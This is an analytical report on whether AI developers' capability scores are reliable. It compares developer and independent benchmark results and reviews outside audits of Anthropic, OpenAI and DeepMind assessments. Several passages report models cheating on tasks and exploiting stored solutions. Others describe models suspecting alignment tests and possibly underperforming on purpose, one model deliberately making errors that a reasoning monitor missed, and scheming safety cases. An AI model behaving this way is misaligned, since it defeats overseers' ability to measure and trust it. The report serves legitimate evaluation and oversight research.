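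Testers can tell whether a model can't answer or is refusing to if they have a version trained not to refuse, with the surrounding filters switched off. If the developer's 35% score came from marking refusals as wrong answers, an outsider with this version could find out. Testing this version would also give a single score for tacit knowledge in place of Astra's two possible scores. But it would not correct weak elicitation, since a fully cooperative model may still need better tools or more time.

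Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers, help outsiders find successes that are not genuine and failures that may be deliberate. With help from an AI review of GPT-5's traces, METR detected many cases of cheating, in which the model got credit without doing the task as intended, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Cheating can change a result substantially. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete at a given success rate. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours without the successes that human reviewers found came from cheating.

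Traces can also weaken a reassuring result. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block release. The model still answered correctly, so it did not appear to be hiding its abilities. But 52% of the traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, while none did in a comparison condition. It might behave differently if it did not suspect a test. Traces themselves are not fully reliable. When OpenAI told Astra to evade detection, a monitor that read its reasoning missed most of its deliberate errors.

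Some developers let outsiders see the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. On a short-answer question, these can show that the model would be right 30% of the time, whereas a single attempt shows only whether it was right that time. This reduces random error without hundreds of repetitions. Developers may also let outsiders fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the outsiders choose. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts don't reach, and it is perhaps the kind of access most likely to move the example from 35% towards 55%. Full access to the model's internal workings also lets a tester alter the calculations inside it, which sometimes uncovers abilities that no question had elicited.

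None of these lets an outsider see what the developer left out of its report. That requires internal documents. The full test results could show that the company ran a test five times and published the lowest score, or reported only results with the safeguards switched on. Searching the training data would help determine whether test answers had leaked into it. Decision records could show whether the company followed its own release policy. Charnock and colleagues describe degrees of disclosure for internal documents too, from a yes-or-no statement about internal results, through a description of the methods, to complete reports and transcripts.

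Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so permission to fine-tune a model may be of little use to a team without time to do it well.

Deeper access also increases the company's risk. An evaluator might use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its design, and a leaked fine-tuning method could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting each person's access and recording what evaluators do. Some more ambitious technical solutions, which would let evaluators study a model without seeing its secrets, are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

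### The UK AI Security Institute's account of its practice

UK AISI has tried to work as a well-equipped outsider, and its experience supports parts of both positions. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it took its present name in February 2025, UK AISI asks for a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune. It also asks for regular technical discussions with the company's most experienced testers, who can explain which elicitation techniques work. By asking for these discussions, UK AISI largely concedes the developers' point about knowledge of the model.

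The institute also asks for the company's internal results so that it can calibrate its own. Comparing the two could expose a setup error if the scores differ widely, but it could also discourage further effort once they match. An evaluator could get most of the benefit and avoid most of the risk by recording its own result before seeing the company's.

Before UK AISI receives a model, it documents and approves the experiments, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, including the kinds of claim it expects to make. This makes it harder to recheck only the unwelcome results. Testers have to adapt their prompts and tools to each model, so the plan specifies only the procedure for adapting them. The institute also keeps the tasks it uses to improve elicitation separate from those it uses to measure ability. Otherwise, the prompts might fit the test questions and make the model look more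 capable than it is.

To save time, UK AISI planned three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying or surprising result leads to one or two weeks of more tailored work, and a serious one leads to several weeks of expert testing, sometimes including studies of how much the model helps people. UK AISI acknowledges that the automated tier has low accuracy and that nobody knows how well it predicts results in the other tiers. A model that scores too low on the automated tests might never reach the people who could bring out its full ability, much as a model might get only light confirmation because the developer measured 35%.

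Secrecy is part of the institute's testing method. Staff see information only if they need it, and the institute uses code names for companies and individual tests. It wants guarantees that companies will not log its questions and doesn't reveal its full testing methods to them. As a government body, it can also draw on national security expertise that it could not publish. Even with these advantages, it considered the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and it did not claim to be close to eliciting a model's full ability.

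### Who finds the auditor's mistakes

A confidential auditor can also be wrong, and secrecy means fewer people could notice. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) discussed a statistical mistake that METR had recently fixed. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR is an experienced evaluator and had no fee at stake, which suggests that skill and independence don't prevent this kind of mistake.

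METR also publishes data that others can use to redo its calculations. A LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, did so with a different statistical model. A statistician who does some work with METR replied that the post's approach to the 80% time horizon was correct and that he had used it too. This exchange could not have happened if METR had given its figures only to a company's board.

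The example also suggests how the public and people with clearance could divide the work. A table of which tasks a model passed is enough to check many of the statistics, even if it omits the tasks themselves. The public could therefore check an auditor's calculations even for a test on biological weapons, while people with clearance judge whether the questions measure the right ability. Confidentiality prevents useful criticism of the auditor only when it covers material that could safely be published.

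Brundage and colleagues' main remedy for auditors' mistakes is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards, could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also suggest measuring how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. These checks might well catch carelessness, but they would be less effective against an assumption that the whole profession shares, because the second team would probably have similar training and might use the same methods. Brundage and colleagues warn that financial auditors, who have long had such oversight, still struggle with conflicts of interest and can follow procedures while missing larger problems.

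### Where the positions disagree

Supporters of all three positions agree that elicitation can be too weak, that outsiders can help, and that some details about weapons should stay secret. They disagree on four questions that evidence could help answer.

Whether developers should lead testing depends partly on how biased their results are. If companies report honestly and elicit better than anyone else, outside tests will mostly produce less accurate numbers, and the developer should lead. The case for either kind of outside control is stronger if outsiders with similar access and budgets repeatedly find dangerous abilities that the company missed. The comparison must be fair, because an outsider's lower score may mean that the company exaggerated or that the outsider used a worse harness.

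It also matters whether reviewers correct a score, reverse a verdict or only improve the wording of a report. If reading the company's methods leads to the same corrections as independent testing, there is less reason to give outsiders costly access to the model. If the important corrections depend on internal records, public critics can't make them. And if they come from people the company would not have invited, neither developer-led testing nor a small profession of auditors is a good substitute for open, contested review.

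Published questions can also enter a model's training data and inflate later scores, so a more open review this year could make next year's evaluation less accurate. But private questions may have wrong answers or unfair scoring that outsiders can't notice. Accuracy depends largely on whether evaluators can keep the questions secret while publishing enough about their methods and results for critics to find mistakes.

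The last is whether anyone can secure the auditor's independence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five large developers sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. An evaluator can avoid relying on a company by testing its models after release, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that METR tested without the company's involvement. But an evaluator working this way lacks the private evidence that makes an audit valuable. An auditor's lack of independence would do the most damage in a confidential audit, because readers can't see the evidence and have little except that independence to rely on. Open, contested review can work with biased participants as long as their biases differ and they can see enough to correct one another.

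## How far developers' scores differ from independent measurements

The most direct way to check developers' results for bias is to compare a developer's score with an outsider's measurement of the same model on the same test. Few such comparisons exist, and almost all of them involve skills that developers advertise, such as science, mathematics and programming. They are good evidence on whether developers exaggerate what their models can do, but much weaker evidence on whether developers underestimate dangerous abilities.

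### Eight models on a science test

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, made the most systematic comparison. It compared scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Epoch treated its own score as each model's true accuracy and calculated a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between its score and the developer's.

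| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
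| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6%, from a third party | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the eight p-values was close to 0.05, the usual threshold for treating a difference as real. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

Mistral should be excluded from any test of developers' honesty, because it had not published a GPQA score and Epoch substituted a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Six of the other seven companies reported a higher score than Epoch measured, and the seven differences average 1.1 points in the companies' favour. If the errors in Epoch's scores are independent, the standard error of that average is √(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) ÷ 7, or about 1.0 point. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9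 to 3.1 points, so the companies may have exaggerated by three points on average or not at all.

Testing each model's gap separately makes a small bias even harder to detect. A gap counts as significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 4 points for Grok 4 and 6 points for Claude Opus 4.1. A company that added three points to its score would usually have gone undetected.

Epoch AI's standard errors also seem too large for comparing its scores with developers' scores. A score varies by chance with the choice of questions and with the model's answers on a given run. The choice of questions matters for a claim about science questions in general, but its effect cancels out when both sides use the same questions, since an easy set raises both scores. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and Epoch runs most models on it 16 times. With that many answers, run-to-run chance can't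 produce a standard error above about 0.9 points, yet Epoch's are between 2.0 and 3.2. If Epoch ran these models as often as most others, most of its standard error comes from the choice of questions, and the test comparing the two sides' scores was too lenient.

A better test would drop that part of the error and add the run-to-run error in the company's own score, which Epoch ignored. This requires knowing how many runs each company averaged, which varies. According to the LessWrong post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic has switched between 5 and 10. Suppose every company averaged 5 runs, Epoch averaged 16, and run-to-run variation accounts for half the variance of a single run's score. The standard error of the average gap would then fall from 1.0 to about 0.4 points, and a gap of 1.1 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

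Even if it is real, a one-point advantage would change a verdict only for a model within a point of the threshold, and it could come from a better prompt as easily as from exaggeration. A larger worry is that the result may not generalise, because multiple-choice questions need little harness and so give developers and independent evaluators few chances to differ. Even on GPQA, some gaps were bigger. Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with an error of 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but could not say which ones. GPQA is also of little use for checking newer models, since Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls it clearly saturated.

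### The FrontierMath gaps

The best-known disagreement concerns FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch built. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch tested the released model the following April and measured about 10%. For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI's score was 32% and Epoch's was 11%. The two sides' tests differed in at least four ways.

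One possible reason for the gap was computing time. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that o3's 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Dataconomy (2025). OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's 10%. If that figure came from the same model and the same problems with ordinary settings, computing time alone could explain the whole gap. OpenAI would also have disclosed the ordinary result, even though most people remembered the higher one.

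The model had changed too. ARC Prize, a foundation that tested o3 before its release, said every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* also quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that OpenAI had optimised the released model more for speed and everyday use.

The problem sets also differed, which can explain at most about 10 points of the 15-point gap. OpenAI appears to have used an early set of 180 problems, and Epoch a later set of 290. OpenAI's exact score was 25.2%, or about 45 of 180 problems. If the later set contained all 180 and o3 failed every added problem, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%, which is about 10 points lower.

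The remaining factor, the harness, is the hardest to assess. OpenAI had prompted o3-mini to use Python, and Epoch suspected that the company also had a more powerful harness. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another LessWrong post, points out that the two sets of results differ in pattern as well as size. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 28% of the hardest problems, close to its 32% overall. Epoch, using a lower reasoning setting, found that the model did much better on the easiest problems than on the others. A good harness might help most with hard problems, but Epoch said it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods and so could not check.

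Some people suspected a fifth explanation, that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but this became public only on the day it announced o3's score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had the solutions, except for those to a set of 50, which Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch was still finalising that set at the time.

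Results for later models don't suggest that leaked answers helped much. If they had, OpenAI's models should do better on the problems whose solutions the company holds. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that on the hardest tier, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held back (50%). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 25% and 55% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the same tier. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had, solving 52% of them and 42% of the others, but Epoch found neither of the model's differences statistically significant. The two groups of problems may not be equally difficult, and these results don't rule out that o3 benefited from leaked answers.

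FrontierMath can no longer show much difference between developers' scores and independent ones for current models, because both are close to 100%. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that compares that older model with the best results so far, lists a top score of 100%. Epoch now allows up to a million tokens per problem, and in June 2026 it released a new version of the test after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

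### One evaluator, two harnesses

In July 2026 OpenAI complained that ARC Prize, the outside group that runs ARC-AGI-3, had scored its model too low. The test is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew long. As a result, the model kept having to work out each game again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score rose to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens, when the company kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old moves.

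OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize has since found an even larger effect in its own tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness. The same outside organisation ran both harnesses, so the 37-point difference isn't due to the evaluator's independence.

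ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they serve different uses. The standard harness score compares models from different companies under equal conditions, while the other score measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Both of Astra's scores were genuine, but this comparison exaggerated its improvement. When both models used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

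ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run its own code, and attributes the performance there to the model and its tools together. That is a good reason not to compare the result with the scores of people who played without tools. Such a result would still matter in a test of hacking ability, because attackers can use tools too.

### Rerunning a test with the developer's harness

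An inflated score is higher than the model can achieve under the conditions the developer describes, for example because the developer trained on the answers or reported its luckiest run. Better elicitation also raises a score, but by bringing out ability the model has. To tell the two apart, an outsider can rerun the test with the developer's harness and see how much of the gap between the developer's score and their own disappears.

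The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tested AI models on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives its results for three OpenAI models with a plain harness, which lets a model type commands and little else, and with OpenAI's Codex. CAIS tested two Anthropic models with the plain harness only. The company that created the benchmark publishes its own measurements in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*.

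| Model | Developer's score | CAIS, plain harness | CAIS, Codex | Scale Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% | 59.1% ± 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% | 50.7% | |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% | 52.1% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | | 51.9% ± 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | | 45.9% ± 3.6 |

With the plain harness, the three OpenAI models scored 7.2, 16.1 and 15.0 points below the company's figures. With Codex, the gaps shrank to 3.0, 3.7 and 0.3 points, so the choice of harness accounts for about four-fifths of the total difference. The remaining gaps are roughly the size of Scale's margin of error, although OpenAI's figure is higher in all three cases. An outsider who used only the plain harness might have accused the company of inflating its smallest model's score by 15 points.

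The outside evaluators also disagree with one another. Scale's score for GPT-5.4 is 8.6 points above CAIS's plain-harness score and slightly above OpenAI's. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's score is between the two outside scores. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model whose developer reported a higher score than both evaluators, and Anthropic's score was just 0.2 points above CAIS's. Scale also published two very different scores for GPT-5, 23.3% in its description of the benchmark and 41.8% on its leaderboard. It allowed some models 50 turns and others 250, which may explain the difference.

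Larger gaps appear in comparisons that are harder to interpret. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) contrast the developer's score of 80% for Claude Fable 5 with a best score of about 60% in Scale's runs. But they acknowledge that Scale had not tested that model, so some of the difference is progress between models. *SWE-bench Pro*, a page from Morph, a company that sells coding tools, compares two scores for the same model. GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% according to its developer and 41.0% according to Scale. Scale used a different harness for that model than for GPT-5.4, and nobody seems to have rerun it with OpenAI's harness, so the 15-point gap could be due to inflation, elicitation or both.

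An outside score can also be too high. CAIS found that a model allowed to run any command could look up the correct solution in a project's stored history or download it, so CAIS blocked both routes. Morph says that a user of the harness behind Scale's newest results found Claude Opus 4.6 exploiting the stored history on 21 of 100 tasks. It is not known whether this affected Scale's published scores.

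### Thousands of scores, few real comparisons

These cases are the ones that attracted attention, so they may not be typical. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, covering about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of its 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them, slightly over half. However, the paper also gives a figure of 7.2% for all the combinations with more than one reporting party, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a comparison.

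The 94 cases don't show that developers exaggerate. They include differences in either direction, and some may be between two outsiders. The count also ignores random error, and on a short test two honest scores can easily be more than 5% apart. For 180 combinations, the collection has results from both a developer and an outsider. In these, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. With so few settings recorded, nobody can work out from these records why the scores differ.

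The database behind much of the collection, described in *Every Eval Ever* (2026), records who ran each test, on which model and with what settings. A researcher could do a more useful study by subtracting the outsider's score from the developer's in each of the 180 cases and averaging the results. If the gaps vary by about 10 points and are independent, the average would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, enough to detect a bias of 2 points. The researcher would still need the missing settings to separate inflation from differences in elicitation.

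Developers could make such studies easier by inviting more outside tests. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download and found third-party evaluations in only eight. In 22 of the reports, the developers copied at least some of the scores for rival models from other publications, so some apparent differences between models may have come from differences in testing.

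### When the lower score is wrong

When a company and an independent tester disagree, the lower, independent score may be the wrong one, because the tester's setup can underestimate the model. In February 2026, Epoch improved its harness and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, an older programming test, and retested important models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that performance improved significantly. The models were the same, so Epoch had been underestimating them. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, requests from its harness kept timing out, so it had to run the test by hand through the ChatGPT website, and the model set a record.

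Outsiders who test a downloadable model often rely on another company to run it, and the choice of company can affect the score more than anything else. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch tested the Chinese model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 different services. The model scored around 80% through the best service but below 40% through two others, so a tester who used either of those two would have badly underestimated it.

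The lower score can still be the right one for some purposes. Epoch's 10% was more useful than OpenAI's 25% to a customer who wanted to know how the released o3 would perform with ordinary settings. The 25% was more useful for assessing danger, because it showed what a similar model could do with more computing power. The same applies to majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and only the most common answer counts. OpenAI once reported scores on a mathematics competition that used 64 answers per question. Comparing such a score with a rival's single attempt is misleading, but the score is still relevant to assessing danger because an attacker can also run a model 64 times.

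A company may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, so reviewers could check whether it runs those tests with a harness as good as the one it used to get the scores it advertises.

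## What outside reviewers changed in developers' capability assessments

Comparing scores is of limited use for dangerous capabilities, because a developer's verdict also depends on how it interprets the scores. Outsiders have examined these interpretations in a few completed reviews, including three on an Anthropic model's ability to automate research, an OpenAI model's potential for misuse after retraining, and a Google DeepMind model's ability to scheme. The reviewers found substantial faults each time but never reversed the developer's verdict.

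### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), dated the same month, rated the risk from automated research and development "very low". The fear is that an AI able to do research on its own could speed up a technical field enough to upset the balance of power between nations, or cause a catastrophe itself if it had dangerous goals. Anthropic focused on AI research, the field it understands best, and treated it as an early sign of what might happen in others.

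Anthropic could no longer use its usual tests to rule the ability out, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of them. On a test of code optimisation, the model reached 427x, well above the 300x that represented 40 hours of human work, according to the marketing site SmarterX (2026). The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools.

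Five people did not choose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) appeared in May. Anthropic had given METR the survey questions, some details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up, and METR could ask questions. METR had similar access for its pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report, when it interviewed key employees and read a draft critique by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team (METR, 2025).

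The correspondence revealed a factual error that readers could not have detected from the public report. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as negative. The accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one blank.

METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as Anthropic had published it and one that assumed two corrections. It expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to describe the harness improvements as "modest", a word the report had left out. Neither correction affected the "very low" rating.

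### What an answer below 50% rules out

The wording of the options mattered more than the missing answer. The lowest option covered every probability from zero to just under 50%, so all sixteen employees would have chosen it whether they all privately put the chance at 1% or at 40%. Sixteen identical answers would therefore give no reason to believe they meant 1% rather than 40%, which few people would call "very low".

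After the follow-up, nobody who had answered the question thought the model was more likely than not to reach the threshold. Anthropic would have had a clear warning if most of the staff had chosen a higher option, but low answers couldn't justify much reassurance.

It's tempting to think that sixteen doubters are more convincing than one. Whether they are depends on how much of their evidence they share. Suppose each employee would have started at 50%, and what they had seen of the model moved them to 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3. If their evidence were entirely independent, the odds would multiply:

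*(2/3)¹⁶ ≈ 0.0015*

The combined probability would then be about 0.15%, which most people would accept as very low. If all sixteen had seen the same evidence, it would still be 40%. Anthropic's employees used the same model at the same company, so their situation is probably closer to the second case, but the survey results aren't enough to determine how close.

A larger survey with the same options would not have solved this, because even a thousand answers of "below 50%" could reflect any probability under 50%. METR called the small sample a minor issue and the coarse options a significant one. It suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people write in any percentage.

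Even precise answers could be wrong. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had led it to doubt that people judge such effects accurately. It was especially sceptical that staff could estimate how much a model they had not used for long would improve with better elicitation.

The survey's wording may also have lowered the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic requires stricter safeguards, and its first line described it as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor.

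It also classed the follow-up as minor, though Anthropic had rechecked only the unwelcome answers. If an employee had misread the question and answered too low, nobody would have corrected the mistake. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Asking all sixteen employees to reconsider in writing would have removed most of the doubt.

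In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's public system card, Zvi had already objected to a release that relied on a survey of employees. METR used the private material to identify exactly what was wrong with the survey.

### From "can't replace a researcher" to "very low risk"

Even a perfect survey would have supported only the first step of Anthropic's argument. METR judged the reasoning and the truth of each step separately.

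| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim itself |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

METR was unsure about the middle step partly because AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. Suppose choosing what to study takes a tenth of a project's time and doing the research takes the rest. An AI that did the research almost instantly would make the project nearly ten times as fast, even though people would still make every major choice. Anthropic's threshold covers only full automation, so a model could speed up research this much without meeting it.

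The survey also had some evidence about partial automation. The same 16 people estimated their own productivity gains at between 30% and 700%, according to SmarterX, with an average of 152%, or about two and a half times their previous output. Those estimates may well be inflated. Anthropic said in its next risk report, published in August 2026, that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Webull (2026). Both statements could be true, because time saved on one task doesn't help much if the next task takes as long as before.

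METR also objected to using AI's ability to do AI research as an early sign of its abilities in other fields. It thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before, say, dangerous biology.

Anthropic's wording also varies. In the report's summary, Anthropic says the model is "far from" full automation, but in the section METR reviewed, it says only that the model is not "at (or very close to)" that point. The survey supports the second phrase better.

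METR accepted the report's conclusion, but says in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report (METR, 2026). Anthropic privately supplied examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes, an analysis of how staff used the model, and its results on a general index of capabilities, which METR found helpful but insufficient. METR was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use without a credible report that it had automated any relevant field.

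The absence of such reports is stronger evidence here than it would be for weapons, because a company that had automated a field of research would have good reason to advertise it. But Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model. The survey had asked about the next three months, and METR published about three months after the release, so it could check the forecast against what had happened. Someone deciding on the release in February would have had only the survey and whatever else Anthropic knew at the time.

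METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic report on the same model, with similar results. Anthropic had claimed that there was little risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its users' work, a risk that depends on the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak and noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Again, METR would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that followed the release.

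### Criticism before the final experiment

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as a downloadable model, so it can't take the model back or stop anyone from retraining it. The company therefore retrained a copy as an attacker might, to see whether it would reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the copy did not reach that level in either field.

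Before the final experiments, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method. The reviewers read an early draft of the paper, descriptions of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. They also questioned the paper's authors for an hour. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not consider whether releasing the model was a good idea.

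METR's account of the review lists 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight, presumably because METR counted one urgent request as only partly met. Across all reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent.

Outside review most clearly improved accuracy on ProtocolQA, a test that requires a model to explain how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so ProtocolQA had unusual influence on the verdict. METR asked for extra checks on the test. OpenAI fixed an earlier version that had overestimated the models' performance, then retested all the models.

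That correction made the models look less dangerous, but some of the other changes probably had the opposite effect. OpenAI added training data about faulty laboratory procedures and tried stronger harnesses, both of which should bring out more ability. It is unclear how much each change affected the results, because OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential and neither METR's account nor the main text of the model card gives scores from before and after the changes.

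METR also asked OpenAI to state what results would count as High, and to justify the choice. This was the urgent request that it considered only partly met. The model card shows why it matters:

| Test | Expert score used for comparison | Result for the tested models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Average, 40% | All above |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Median, 42% | All below |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Consensus, 54% | All below |
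| Tacit knowledge | 80th percentile, 63% | All above |
| Tacit knowledge | Consensus, 80% | All below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile, 36.4% | All below |

On the tacit-knowledge test, every model, including the retrained gpt-oss, beat the 80th-percentile expert but fell short of the experts' consensus. If OpenAI had set the threshold at the 80th percentile, as it did for TroubleshootingBench, every model would have exceeded it. That might not have changed the verdict, since OpenAI weighs all the evidence together. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI chose the higher standard before or after it saw the scores.

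OpenAI first replied that it uses a "holistic process" to decide. When METR raised the issue again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had registered them. OpenAI published such thresholds for GPT-6 Astra a year later, but nothing in the public record shows that METR's request contributed.

OpenAI also claimed that the release would not significantly advance what downloadable models could do in biology. SecureBio's tests initially gave some reason to doubt this. The retrained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the most capable downloadable model in biology when SecureBio began, although nobody had retrained the DeepSeek model and its browsing software introduced some uncertainty. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the review, and in OpenAI's own tests, they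 performed roughly as well as the retrained gpt-oss. SecureBio's comparison was therefore out of date before OpenAI released the model, though SecureBio had made no mistake.

### DeepMind's two conditions for severe harm

Outside reviewers examined DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro without running new tests or using private evidence. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, which would make it safe in this respect if both are necessary.

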